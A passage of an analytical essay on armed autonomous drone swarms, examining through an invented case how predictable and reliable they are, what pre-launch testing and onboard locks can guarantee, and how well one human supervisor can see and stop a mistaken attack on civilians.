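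A swarm's predictability also depends on who is trying to predict it. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, report that a machine's predictability and understandability vary with its surroundings and with how well its users can understand it. An engineer who knows the composition rule can foresee that drones without neighbours will make more mistakes, but a supervisor who has heard only that the swarm recognises armoured vehicles cannot. This difference hardly matters if the square is empty desert.

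Nobody can reasonably demand certainty. According to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), only a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and everything else is predictable to a degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. There is no settled view on how high that probability should be. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the 2020 press release for Holland Michel's first study, said it was unclear how to measure or enforce any such threshold.

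### When less predictable drones make a more reliable swarm

Reliability is how consistently a system achieves its assigned result, whatever path it takes. It differs from predictability because a system can fail predictably, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out. A drone whose battery always dies after 25 minutes will predictably fail to complete a 30-minute search.

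Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that emergent behaviour can make individual drones less predictable but the swarm as a whole more reliable.

Suppose, for example, that the square contains ten armoured vehicles, each drone has a 30 per cent chance of being shot down, and every drone that gets through destroys the vehicle it attacks. If the commander assigns four drones to each vehicle in advance, the attack destroys all ten about 92 per cent of the time. In the other 8 per cent, at least one vehicle escapes because the enemy has shot down all four of its attackers, even though spare drones are still flying elsewhere. If the drones reassign themselves as they take losses, any ten survivors are enough. The chance of having fewer than ten is less than one in a billion, but nobody knows beforehand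 which drone will attack which vehicle.

Trusilo also thinks that unpredictable drones are harder to defend against. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone from the company Halcon, which he expects to behave in innovative and therefore unpredictable ways. He has no trial results to support this part of his case, so it is still conjecture. He concludes that opponents who object to unpredictable drones and proponents who point to the reliable swarm each have a valid position at the level they are assessing.

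Neither level includes the people on the ground. A swarm that destroys all ten armoured vehicles it was assigned has achieved its result, even if it also destroys four tractors.

Designers can even make a swarm more reliable in a way that endangers more tractors. Suppose that three drones look at each object. Each of them recognises a real armoured vehicle 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a tractor for one 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The results then depend on the composition rule:

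| Condition for attacking | Chance of attacking an armoured vehicle | Chance of attacking a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, acting alone, identifies a target | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three does | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three do | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 51.2% | 0.1% |

The majority rule performs better than the single drone on both measures, which supports Trusilo and shows that coordination can protect bystanders. But a buyer who considered only the chance of attacking armoured vehicles would choose the rule under which the swarm attacks more than a quarter of the tractors it examines.

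*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, which gives defenders of the concept a way to repair it. If the task is to destroy armoured vehicles and leave everything else alone, a swarm that hits tractors is unreliable. That seems the right way to use the word, but it makes reliability much harder to establish. Testers can count how many armoured vehicles the swarm finds in a field, but they can't test it on every other object it might mistake for one.

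### A shell, a mine, a dog and a platoon

People already use many things whose exact behaviour they can't foresee. An artillery crew does not know where a particular shell will land, but it knows how shells scatter. Gunners measure the scatter by the probable error, which is the distance short of or beyond the average point of impact within which half the shells land. If the probable error is 25 metres, about one shell in 290 will land 100 metres or more beyond the average point. A commander planning to fire 100 shells at a position 100 metres in front of a house can calculate that there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that at least one will fly that far, and can decide not to fire. The number of shells and the size of the blast limit the harm. The calculation does not hold if someone has entered the wrong coordinates, because the whole pattern then falls in the wrong place.

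A landmine acts more predictably than a shell. It stays where soldiers laid it and explodes when something presses on it hard enough. But its victims are unpredictable. An anti-vehicle mine may go off under a tank next week or under a loaded farm trailer ten years after the war. The harm is limited mainly because the mine cannot move, and also by any fences, maps or self-destruct timers. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, likewise gives a static position as one reason why automatic guns against incoming projectiles have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons.

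A police dog chasing a suspect chooses its own route, and its handler cannot explain the choice. But the handler knows from long training what the dog tends to do and can usually call it off, and the dog can bite only one person at a time. Training is a less reliable guide to how a dog will behave in unfamiliar conditions. According to a widely repeated account, Soviet handlers in the Second World War used stationary tanks to teach dogs to carry explosives under tanks, and in battle some of the dogs shied away from the moving German tanks and ran back to the Soviet lines.

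An infantry platoon can carry out an order in far more ways than a dog can, but soldiers know what the order is for. A soldier who has been ordered to destroy armoured vehicles and sees a farmer on a tractor can recognise that the order does not cover the farmer, and can ask by radio if in doubt. Discipline and the threat of punishment also limit the harm soldiers do, although some have committed massacres that their commanders did not foresee.

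The swarm in the invented case resembles both artillery and a minefield. Like a gunner, the commander knows roughly where the harm can fall, provided the drones' weapons lock outside the square, but the square covers 16 square kilometres. Inside it, the swarm is more like a moving minefield, attacking whatever fits its target profile. Its short mission is an advantage over mines. Multiplying area by time gives 8 square-kilometre-hours for the swarm and nearly 8,800 for ten hectares of mines left for a decade. Unlike mines, however, the drones search for their targets.

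As with the dog, people know much of what the swarm tends to do only from watching it in practice. But the swarm has 40 drones, each able to kill, and no handler runs behind them.

Comparing the invented swarm to a platoon would be a poor defence of it, even though a commander gives both a task and leaves the details to them. Commanders can leave details to soldiers because soldiers understand the purpose of an order. In 2019, Verbruggen wrote that machines were not capable of semantic understanding, and that researchers disagreed about whether machines would be able to grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the drones in the invented case only classify vehicles and divide up the work, and their software contains no representation of why anyone wants the vehicles destroyed.

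### Surprising the enemy

Armies also have a reason to want unpredictability, because a gun crew that can foresee where the next drone will come from can aim there in advance. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) traces much of the military interest in swarms to John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They proposed that small, dispersed units should converge on a target from many directions, scatter, and recombine for another attack. Verbruggen adds that decentralised swarms are good at finding new solutions to assigned problems. An enemy is less likely to have prepared for these solutions, but the swarm's own commander may not expect them either.

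Hälterlein argues that a military that copies the useful properties of natural swarms will also inherit their risks. He says commanders therefore try to avoid governing a swarm too much or too little.

Some of a swarm's advantage does not depend on unpredictability. Forty drones arriving from eight directions in the same second could overwhelm a single gun even if their owner had fixed every route a week earlier. An owner can also make routes look random to the enemy and still know them. If the drones take their routes from a random-number generator that starts from a secret number, the owner can run the same generator from the same number and get the same routes.

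In principle, a swarm's routes can be unpredictable to the enemy while its targets are predictable to its owner. The enemy needs to know where and when the drones will arrive so that it can aim its guns. The safety of bystanders such as the farmer depends mostly on what the drones attack once they get there.

Predicting the swarm becomes harder once it starts reacting to the battle. The owner cannot use the secret number to work out which drones the enemy will shoot down or how the rest will respond. The enemy may then be able to predict the swarm better than its owner can, because the enemy chooses where to lay smoke and which vehicles to replace with decoys. By studying a captured drone, the enemy might even be able to provoke an attack on the village.

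The "owner" is also several people, who may not know the same things. Verbruggen contrasts two American air-defence systems. Commanders using the ship-based Aegis write a specific doctrine for each mission and limit how the system may act in particular situations. Patriot operators choose from modes that the system's designers programmed beforehand. A weapon like Patriot may be quite predictable to its designers but still surprise its operators.

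### Known and unknown errors

People may know how often a type of mistake happens even if they can't foresee a particular one. In the United States, companies that operate self-driving cars on public roads must report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is engaged. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) describes an analysis of the San Francisco reports that identified four general types of crash, one of which involved missed detections. Engineers can learn from the reports what kinds of failure to expect, but not when the next crash will happen. Armies publish no comparable record for armed swarms, and an enemy can change the conditions from one battle to the next.

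Under the 500-metre majority rule from the earlier example, a drone looking at a tractor makes a wrong decision about 2.6 per cent of the time before any losses. If the square contains 20 tractors and the drones examine each one once, the commander can expect about one wrong attack every two missions. The commander can use this figure to weigh the risk and perhaps cancel the mission, but knowing it does not make the mission acceptable.

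Now suppose that heavy losses also change how the drones combine their readings, in a way nobody has examined. The commander then has no figure to multiply by 20, and the chance of a wrong decision could be 1 per cent or 60 per cent. The first premise is strongest here, because the commander can neither predict the particular mistake nor reliably estimate how likely it is.

UNIDIR describes the failures of autonomous systems as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". It calls them "known unknowns", meaning that people know a system will fail at some point but not how. Some of these failures can be anticipated, however, such as the extra mistakes that losses cause under the majority rule. But an engineer can't calculate the effect of an interaction that nobody has thought of.

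Single weapons can have unknown errors too, as the wrong coordinates show, but in a swarm many drones can also make the same mistake together. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 40 makes a wrong attack once in 1,000 missions, independently of the others. The swarm averages 0.04 wrong attacks per mission, almost always one at a time. In a second swarm of 40, the drones copy one another's classifications, and once in 1,000 missions all of them make a wrong attack. The average and the error rate of each drone are the same as in the first swarm. Even an engineer who knew that error rate exactly could not tell from it whether a swarm was likely to make many wrong attacks at once, which could destroy a village.

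Spazian and colleagues think that unintended risks from hidden interactions, such as those among the members of a swarm, may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

### Which version of the premise survives

Emergence does not always make a swarm unpredictable. The particles in Vicsek's model reliably align when there is little noise, even though nobody can tell in advance which way they will go. Drones that reassign themselves to new targets can destroy the same ten vehicles more reliably than drones with fixed targets. Verbruggen herself calls only certain kinds of swarm inherently unpredictable.

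*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible. The context and limits of its use usually matter far more. For example, the same 40 drones have few chances to hit the wrong thing in ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but many in half an hour over farmland where people are fighting.

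A narrower premise still holds. The people who launch a decentralized swarm into an open area, against an enemy trying to disrupt it, often cannot reliably estimate how likely the swarm as a group is to cause rare but serious harm. Attacks on the wrong kind of target are the clearest example. Engineers may nevertheless be able to guarantee some things, such as that the swarm stays inside the square.

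It also leaves commanders room to tighten the operating limits they set before launch, or to choose a place with fewer civilians. They can require all three drones to agree before an attack, although on the figures above the swarm would then miss nearly half of the armoured vehicles. Even that rule offers little protection if the drones copy one another's mistakes.

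## What testing before launch can establish

Commanders lack an estimate of how likely a swarm is to cause rare but serious harm. According to a primer on swarms from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, testing cannot provide one because "the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be validated and verified". The primer adds that using swarms may therefore violate international law.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose. Verbruggen claims, more narrowly than the primer, that engineers can verify each drone but can't verify the group from the programming of single drones. Mathematical models of the whole group also often fail in practice, because the drones don't act in sync, none has access to the state of the whole swarm, and programmers add randomness so that the drones don't all do the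 same thing at once. Even so, she calls verifying a swarm "not fundamentally impossible" and notes that researchers are working on it.

*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that a 2004 study found no mathematical method sufficient to assure the behaviour of a planned swarm of spacecraft. Several methods can now establish something about a swarm, but each depends on assumptions about the place where it will fly.

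### What each method can guarantee

Simulation is the cheapest method. Testers run the swarm's software thousands of times in a simulated landscape, varying the wind, the number of drones lost and the positions of vehicles, and count how often something goes wrong. If the drones attack a tractor in 12 of 4,000 runs, the estimated rate is 0.3 per cent. But each run covers only one instance of the swarm's behaviour, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). The estimate also holds only for the landscape that the testers built.

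Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of failure instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Engineers describe the swarm as a set of states, with a probability for each change from one state to another, and a program works out the chance of reaching a bad state by any path. Suppose a drone has a 2 per cent chance each minute of permanently losing contact with its neighbours, and a drone that has lost contact has a 0.5 per cent chance each minute of wrongly attacking a tractor. If all other mistakes are ignored, the chance that a given drone makes such an attack in a 30-minute mission is 3.5 per cent. If jamming raises the chance of losing contact to 10 per cent a minute, the chance of such an attack rises to 9.7 per cent. Both figures are correct for their assumptions, but the program can't determine which one applies to the coming battle.

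The same is true of target recognition. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) represents the robot's machine-learned perception as a set of probabilities. This is a sensible approach, but any error in those probabilities carries through to the result.

Engineers also have to keep the model small enough to check. If they count how many of the 40 drones are in each of ten states, and ignore which drones they are, the 10⁴⁰ joint states shrink to about two billion. But the model then leaves out the drones' positions, so it can't show which drones are close enough to mislead one another. Engineers can prove that some rules hold without fixing the number of drones. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a way to prove that a group of any size will never reach a forbidden state, such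 as two agents being in a restricted area at once. The proof assumes that every agent behaves as modelled.

Field trials expose drones to real wind and radio conditions, so testers don't have to model them, but they do have to assume that the battlefield will resemble the test range. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) gives the usual order for testing a single drone: software simulation, tests with the real electronics, controlled flights and finally field flights. Many commercial developers go straight to real flights, while swarm researchers more often stop before field flights. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers and found that 8 per cent reported any outdoor experiment and only 1 per cent reported flying more than three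 drones outdoors.

One experiment put a run-time monitor, which is software that checks what a drone is about to do and stops it from breaking a rule, on each of eight quadcopters. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. The researchers then ordered all the drones to the same point, as a faulty swarm controller might. The monitors detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

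About 40 per cent of the radio messages never arrived. The researchers calculated a 99 per cent chance that at least one of five successive messages would get through (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99). This calculation holds only if losing one message doesn't make losing the next more likely. It doesn't hold under jamming, because a jammer that blocks one message will probably block the next four too.

Other recent tests have involved similarly small groups or taken place in simulation. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) moved group behaviours from a simulator to eight small wheeled robots. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) tested a method for excluding malicious robots in simulations that reached 500 legitimate robots and 500 malicious ones, and the method never excluded a legitimate robot. The data on how far robots could trust each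 other's signals came from experiments with real robots. The researchers explained that swarms of that size are difficult to test in hardware because of time, batteries and space.

### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

Existing standards for robots mostly cover one machine at a time. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for assuring the safety of a whole swarm. The researchers, from the universities of Bristol and York, adapted it from York's guidance on machine learning. Their example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 people. The process has six stages:

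1. Scoping. Engineers list what could go wrong for the group, such as robots blocking a critical path, and trace how one robot's failure could spread to its neighbours.
2. Safety requirements. They turn each hazard into a number. The cloakroom swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second, and fewer than 10 per cent of its robots may stand still outside the delivery site at any time. Separate requirements cover a swarm in which some robots have failed.
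3. Data. They decide which slopes, obstacles and faults the tests must include, and how much each robot can know. A cloakroom robot can exchange data only with others within five metres.
4. Modelling. They design the rules for single robots, or let a program evolve them, until the group does its job.
5. Verification. They match each requirement to a method. A broken wheel is hard to describe in a formal model, so they test it in simulation or on real robots, while a probabilistic model suits the question of how long robots stand still.
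6. Deployment. They record how everyday use is likely to differ from the tests, then try the swarm in a controlled area where someone can shut all of it down.

At each stage the engineers also write out why the evidence supports the safety claims, and these arguments together form the safety case.

AERoS answers the Lowy Institute's claim in principle, because engineers can set a requirement for the whole group without predicting each robot's path. For the 40 drones, they could require that fewer than one mission in 1,000 involve an attack on a tractor, even after the swarm loses half its members. They would then have to test the swarm under heavy losses, which might well have exposed the fault in the invented case.

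In practice there is much less evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues left a worked example of the entire process to future work. A safety engineer reviewed their requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulated copy of a laboratory measuring 4 metres by 4 metres. The exception was the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that show the robots where they are, which no army can expect farmers to do.

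A precise numerical limit can also be very hard to test. Another requirement allows high-speed collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. Chance alone makes a count of a million collisions vary by about 0.1 per cent, so testers would need to record at least that many to detect such a rise, which would take more than 2,700 years at one collision a day.

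### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the 40 drones, as a group, attack the wrong kind of target in a fraction p of missions. If the missions are independent, the chance of n missions in a row without such an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound. For half-hour missions with 40 drones, the cost of lowering the bound rises quickly:

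| Clean missions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Drone flights | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,200 | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 120,000 | 1,500 |

The drones in the swarm described earlier copy one another's mistakes, and once in 1,000 missions they all make a wrong attack. That swarm would have about a three in four chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. An army that bought it because it passed those trials, and then flew it on 1,000 missions, should expect one such mass attack.

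The formula also depends on what counts as a trial. The table's 300 missions each contain 40 drone flights, but if one drone's mistake spreads to the rest, those flights are not independent and n is still 300. Using all 12,000 flights as n would then give an upper bound of 0.025 per cent, which is too low. The 140 forced collisions that Phillips and colleagues detected would give an upper bound of about 2 per cent if they were independent. But that total counts each drone separately, and the full eight-drone swarm flew only six times. For a fault that affects the whole swarm at once, those six flights may be the only relevant trials, and six trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

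Separate missions are also not always independent. If testers fly 300 missions over the same field with the same two tractors, they have run 300 tests of the swarm's coordination but little more than two of its ability to recognise tractors.

The bound applies to conditions like those of the trials, but an enemy looks for other conditions. A group failure that needs smoke from one direction and the loss of two particular drones may occur once in 1,000 ordinary missions, but nearly every time against an enemy who has discovered the combination. Testers can imitate this search. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes software that searches for false position signals that could cause collisions in a simulated swarm. However, testers can't work out how often a real enemy will succeed.

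Test results apply only to swarms of the size tested, unless the engineers can show that the behaviour in question doesn't depend on the number of drones. If 40 drones fly 300 missions without problems, that doesn't establish how the 20 left after heavy fire will behave, or how a swarm of 80 would.

A software update also raises doubt about whether earlier trials still count. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, studied Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system from the University of Notre Dame that manages several drones. Over 18 months its developers recorded 889 changes to the code, and one new feature introduced a fault. If an army's software changed that often, each version would last less than a day on average, far too short for 3,000 half-hour trials. Engineers can still use some earlier results if they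 can show that a change doesn't affect the behaviour they tested, but this is hard to show when drones interact.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Chambers and colleagues also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied and awkward inputs to make it fail, to find faults more quickly than ordinary missions would. In 248 hours of computing they ran 11,160 simulated tests, varying the flight mode, when a command arrived and the disturbances around the drone. Seventy-seven runs failed, and the researchers traced them to eight real faults and three false alarms. The developers had found one of the eight in 18 months of work that included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

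In one of these faults, the drone did not respond when an operator tried to take manual control during take-off. The command failed in all 20 runs when it was sent within a second, in 65 per cent of runs when it was sent after one to five seconds, and never when it was sent later. A tester who always waited six seconds would therefore have missed the fault.

The researchers chose awkward moments on purpose, so 77 failures in 11,160 tests doesn't show how often a drone would fail in normal use. A fuzzing search that found no failures also wouldn't prove that the drones had no faults. Repeated ordinary trials can put a bound on the failure rate but will usually miss a rare fault, so fuzzing and ordinary trials complement each other.

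The faults in Drone Response concerned how one drone handled commands, but a group failure can depend on the order in which dozens of messages arrive, on random choices in each drone's software and on which drone saw the tractor first. In a simulator, engineers can save the random numbers and replay a run exactly. Outdoors they can't replay the wind or the radio interference, so the drones' logs may show what happened without letting engineers reproduce it. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 more missions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. After a repair, they need another 3,000 missions without the failure to support a claim that the rate is now below one in 1,000.

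### The gap between simulation and the field

Simulators could supply those thousands of missions in a few days, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated swarm. Small differences between the simulated and real swarms matter. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, mentions that unexpected behaviour can arise when control signals run at a different rate or when the simulator leaves out safety checks.

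In an experiment in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a built-in safety feature that the simulation lacked. It made them slow down and turn away from each other, or stop farther apart. Most of the group behaviours remained recognisable, but one set of robots, trained to spread out, did something more like gathering together. Engineers therefore have to include safety features in the trials, because adding one afterwards can change the behaviour they tested.

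Radio is another weak point. The simulator that Phillips and colleagues used had an ideal network, with no delays or lost messages. Outdoors, the drones lost two messages in five, and the slowest to arrive took 2.8 seconds, most of the four seconds that the monitors looked ahead. The monitors had enough processing power to handle nearly 4,000 drones, but the researchers expect the radio network to fail with far fewer.

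Simulation can also show faults that don't exist. Chambers and colleagues repeated six of their simulated failures with a real drone. Four recurred, and one of them nearly ended in a crash. The other two involved the geofence, a boundary programmed into the drone's software. On the real drone, the geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected.

Researchers disagree about how to close the gap between simulation and reality. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* describes a pessimistic simulator, in which the robots had less ability than the real ones, so that whatever worked in simulation had a margin to spare. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) calls the gap "prohibitively large" for swarms because of their complex and chaotic dynamics, and argues that some of the exploring and validating has to happen on physical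 robots. A pessimistic simulator is probably more practical for a swarm of 40, but engineers have to know which way it should err. If the simulated camera misses many armoured vehicles, the simulation will understate the mission's chance of success, but it may also greatly understate the risk to the tractors.

### Guaranteeing what the swarm will not do

The collision monitors on the eight quadcopters worked without any forecast of the mission. They didn't need to establish why all the drones were heading for the same point, only that two boxes overlapped. In the same way, the weapon lock that keeps attacks inside the square needs no forecast of which vehicles the 40 drones will choose. Some governments want to make operating limits compulsory. Whether a drone can enforce a limit by itself depends on what it has to measure:

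| Limit | Check on board | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon stays locked unless the target lies inside the square | A false position |
| Time | The weapon locks after 30 minutes | A faulty clock |
| Number of attacks | The weapon locks once the drone has used its quota | A faulty counter, or a quota that depends on radio |
| Target type | The weapon stays locked unless the software classifies the target as an armoured vehicle | A wrong classification |

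The time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a drone can count 30 minutes without a satellite signal or a radio link. The area limit needs a margin for error. If positions may be wrong by up to 100 metres, engineers can lock a drone's weapons whenever it is within 100 metres of an edge, which rules out firing in about a tenth of the square. That margin doesn't help against an enemy who shifts the drones' apparent position by a kilometre, so the drones also need a way to check the positions they get from satellites, for example by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

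A limit on the number of attacks is easy to enforce for one drone but harder for a group. If each drone in a swarm of 40 can attack once, the swarm can make up to 40 attacks, but suppose the commander wants no more than ten. The drones could keep a joint count by radio, but under jamming a drone can't check whether the others have already made ten attacks. The safe solution is to give ten of the drones one permit each before launch. If the enemy shoots down 30 per cent of the drones, about three permits are lost on average. The drones could pass permits on by radio, provided that each gives up its own before sending it. A permit is then lost if the message is lost, but if a drone sent its permit before giving it up, two drones could hold the same one.

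These locks hold only if nothing else on the drone can override them. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) applies civil aviation standards and proposes a separate monitor that limits what the swarm can do, independent of the software that replans its mission. It offers a theoretical argument and no flight results. If the monitor is software, an attacker may also gain access to it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) therefore puts the final safeguard outside the digital system. For the time limit, that could be a simple electrical timer that cuts the firing circuit.

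No comparable lock exists for target type. The drone can confirm that its software classified a vehicle as armoured, but the vehicle may still be a tractor. To check the classification, the monitor would need another way of recognising vehicles. As with several drones voting, this helps only to the extent that the two methods make different mistakes, and both might mistake a tractor towing a long metal boom for an armoured vehicle. A second method reduces the error rate but can't guarantee a correct classification, and testers would have to estimate the remaining errors from trials, which are subject to the same 3/n difficulties.

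Commanders can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting where drones may attack instead of relying on them to recognise targets. If they had barred attacks within 500 metres of the village centre, they would have given up about 5 per cent of the square. As long as the drones' position readings were accurate, the lock would have protected any tractor inside that circle, however the software classified it. A farmer ploughing two kilometres away would still have depended on the classifier to identify the tractor correctly.

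## What one supervisor can see, understand and stop

If a drone's software takes that farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle, the supervisor is the only person left who can prevent the attack. The critics' second premise is that the supervisor can't do so in time. Preventing it requires five things:

1. Seeing: the screen shows what the swarm is doing, including what each drone is about to attack.
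2. Understanding: the supervisor can tell from the screen what the swarm will do next.
3. Time: the supervisor can reach a decision before the drone strikes.
4. A link: the command reaches the drones.
5. A useful command: the drones' response makes matters better.

All five conditions have to hold at once. A supervisor who sees the mistake but has no radio link can't help the farmer, and neither can one who has a link but is looking at another drone.

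### How many robots one person can direct

Researchers have a simple formula for how many separately controlled robots one person can handle, a number they call the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check it and give it a new instruction. If a robot can manage alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 10, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7. After dealing with one robot, the operator has time for six others before the first needs attention again.

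The formula assumes that robots need help one after another and that the operator loses no time switching between them. If the operator needs five seconds to recall what the next robot was doing, each interaction in effect takes 15 seconds, and the fan-out drops to five. An operator could direct 40 drones at ten seconds each only if each drone could manage alone for six and a half minutes. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

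A supervisor can avoid this limit by commanding the swarm as a group. An order to search the northern half of the square takes as long to give to 400 drones as to four, because the drones divide the work among themselves. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military and engineering work, explains that larger teams need this because one person giving instructions one at a time can't choose a route, resolve a collision, assign an objective and restore a radio link for every aircraft before the situation changes.

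However, the supervisor can't use a group command to check whether every target is an armoured vehicle, and has to examine each attack's target separately. Suppose that 20 of the 40 drones begin attacks within 60 seconds and that the supervisor needs 15 seconds to examine each target. The supervisor can check four, and the other 16 attacks go ahead without a check. If one of the 20 targets is a tractor and the supervisor chooses which to check at random, the chance of examining the tractor is one in five.

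Five supervisors could check all 20 if they divided them up without overlap. Software could also show one supervisor the least certain classifications first, but this wouldn't help if it had misclassified the tractor with high confidence, because the tractor would then be at the bottom of the list. Or the drones could circle until the supervisor approved each attack, as Pasika's do. This would keep the supervisor in the loop, but the last drone would wait five minutes, and its target might have driven away by then.

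### Seeing the swarm and predicting its movements

People are fairly good at recognising what a swarm is doing as a whole. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested whether people could pick out three kinds of movement against background noise: robots converging on a point, flocking, and spreading out. Participants recognised all three well, and convergence most easily. How long they watched affected how well they recognised flocking.

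In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016), the same researchers compared four ways of displaying a swarm to people who had to predict its future state. They report that people predicted as accurately from the swarm's average position and an ellipse drawn round it as from a display of every robot, but less accurately from displays of only a few "leader" robots. So a supervisor who needs to know whether the swarm is drifting towards the edge of its square may not have to follow 40 moving dots. But the ellipse doesn't show whether a drone inside it is diving at a tank or a tractor.

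In his doctoral dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) explains that limited bandwidth and simple hardware often prevent a swarm from reporting its full state, and that a full report might overwhelm the operator anyway. He adds that operators typically can't address individual robots in a swarm. A supervisor who spots one drone making a mistake may therefore have to stop all 40, and may hesitate to abandon the mission on uncertain information.

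The screen also shows the supervisor what the software has concluded. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on using swarms in disasters, points out that software has already filtered, combined, scored and prioritised what operators see. If the display marks every object classified as an armoured vehicle with the same red symbol, a tractor misclassified as an armoured vehicle gets that symbol too. The supervisor needs the camera picture to find the mistake.

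Hunt and colleagues tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking by Reynolds's rules. The drones came in four colours, and partway through each clip one drone vanished. Participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones differed little from one clip to the next. Adding eight drones lowered accuracy, and removing eight improved it. One participant said that going from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance". Participants also tended to report a higher workload after a small reduction than after no change, perhaps because the effort of following the larger group had carried over.

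These results only modestly support the critics. Participants were no less accurate when the swarm shrank, as it would under enemy fire, though they might be if a second group of drones arrived to replace the losses. The researchers note that software could often flag a missing drone automatically. They suggest that in practice operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, but the experiment did not test either activity.

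### Commands that come too early

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot's work gets worse while nobody attends to it, which is usually true of separately controlled robots. But a swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it's ready for the next, according to the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018). Researchers call this neglect benevolence, because leaving the swarm alone for a while can improve the result.

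In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each steered a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a square 100 metres across, looking for 40 coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the operator had to keep the swarm together. When the operator sent a new heading, each robot's estimate of it contained a random error. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with those of their neighbours, as Vicsek's particles do, until their headings mostly matched.

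The errors returned each time the operator set a new heading. Operators who sent commands in quick succession had more control over the swarm's direction but tended to split it into separate groups. Participants could also order the robots to move closer together, but doing this too early and too often led to larger heading errors. Some participants waited for the headings to settle before giving this order and others gave it sooner, and both approaches worked well enough.

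Two later papers developed the idea. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved mathematically that the effect exists for one class of systems and showed how to calculate the best moment for a command. It suggested that software could help, since people have a limited ability to judge that moment. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people could learn to time their commands almost optimally, and did better with displays that showed how closely the robots agreed.

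For an armed swarm, a badly timed correction could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose the supervisor sees the 40 drones approaching the village and sends three new headings in ten seconds. The swarm breaks up, and some drones lose their neighbours. Under the majority rule described earlier, this makes them more likely to attack a tractor by mistake.

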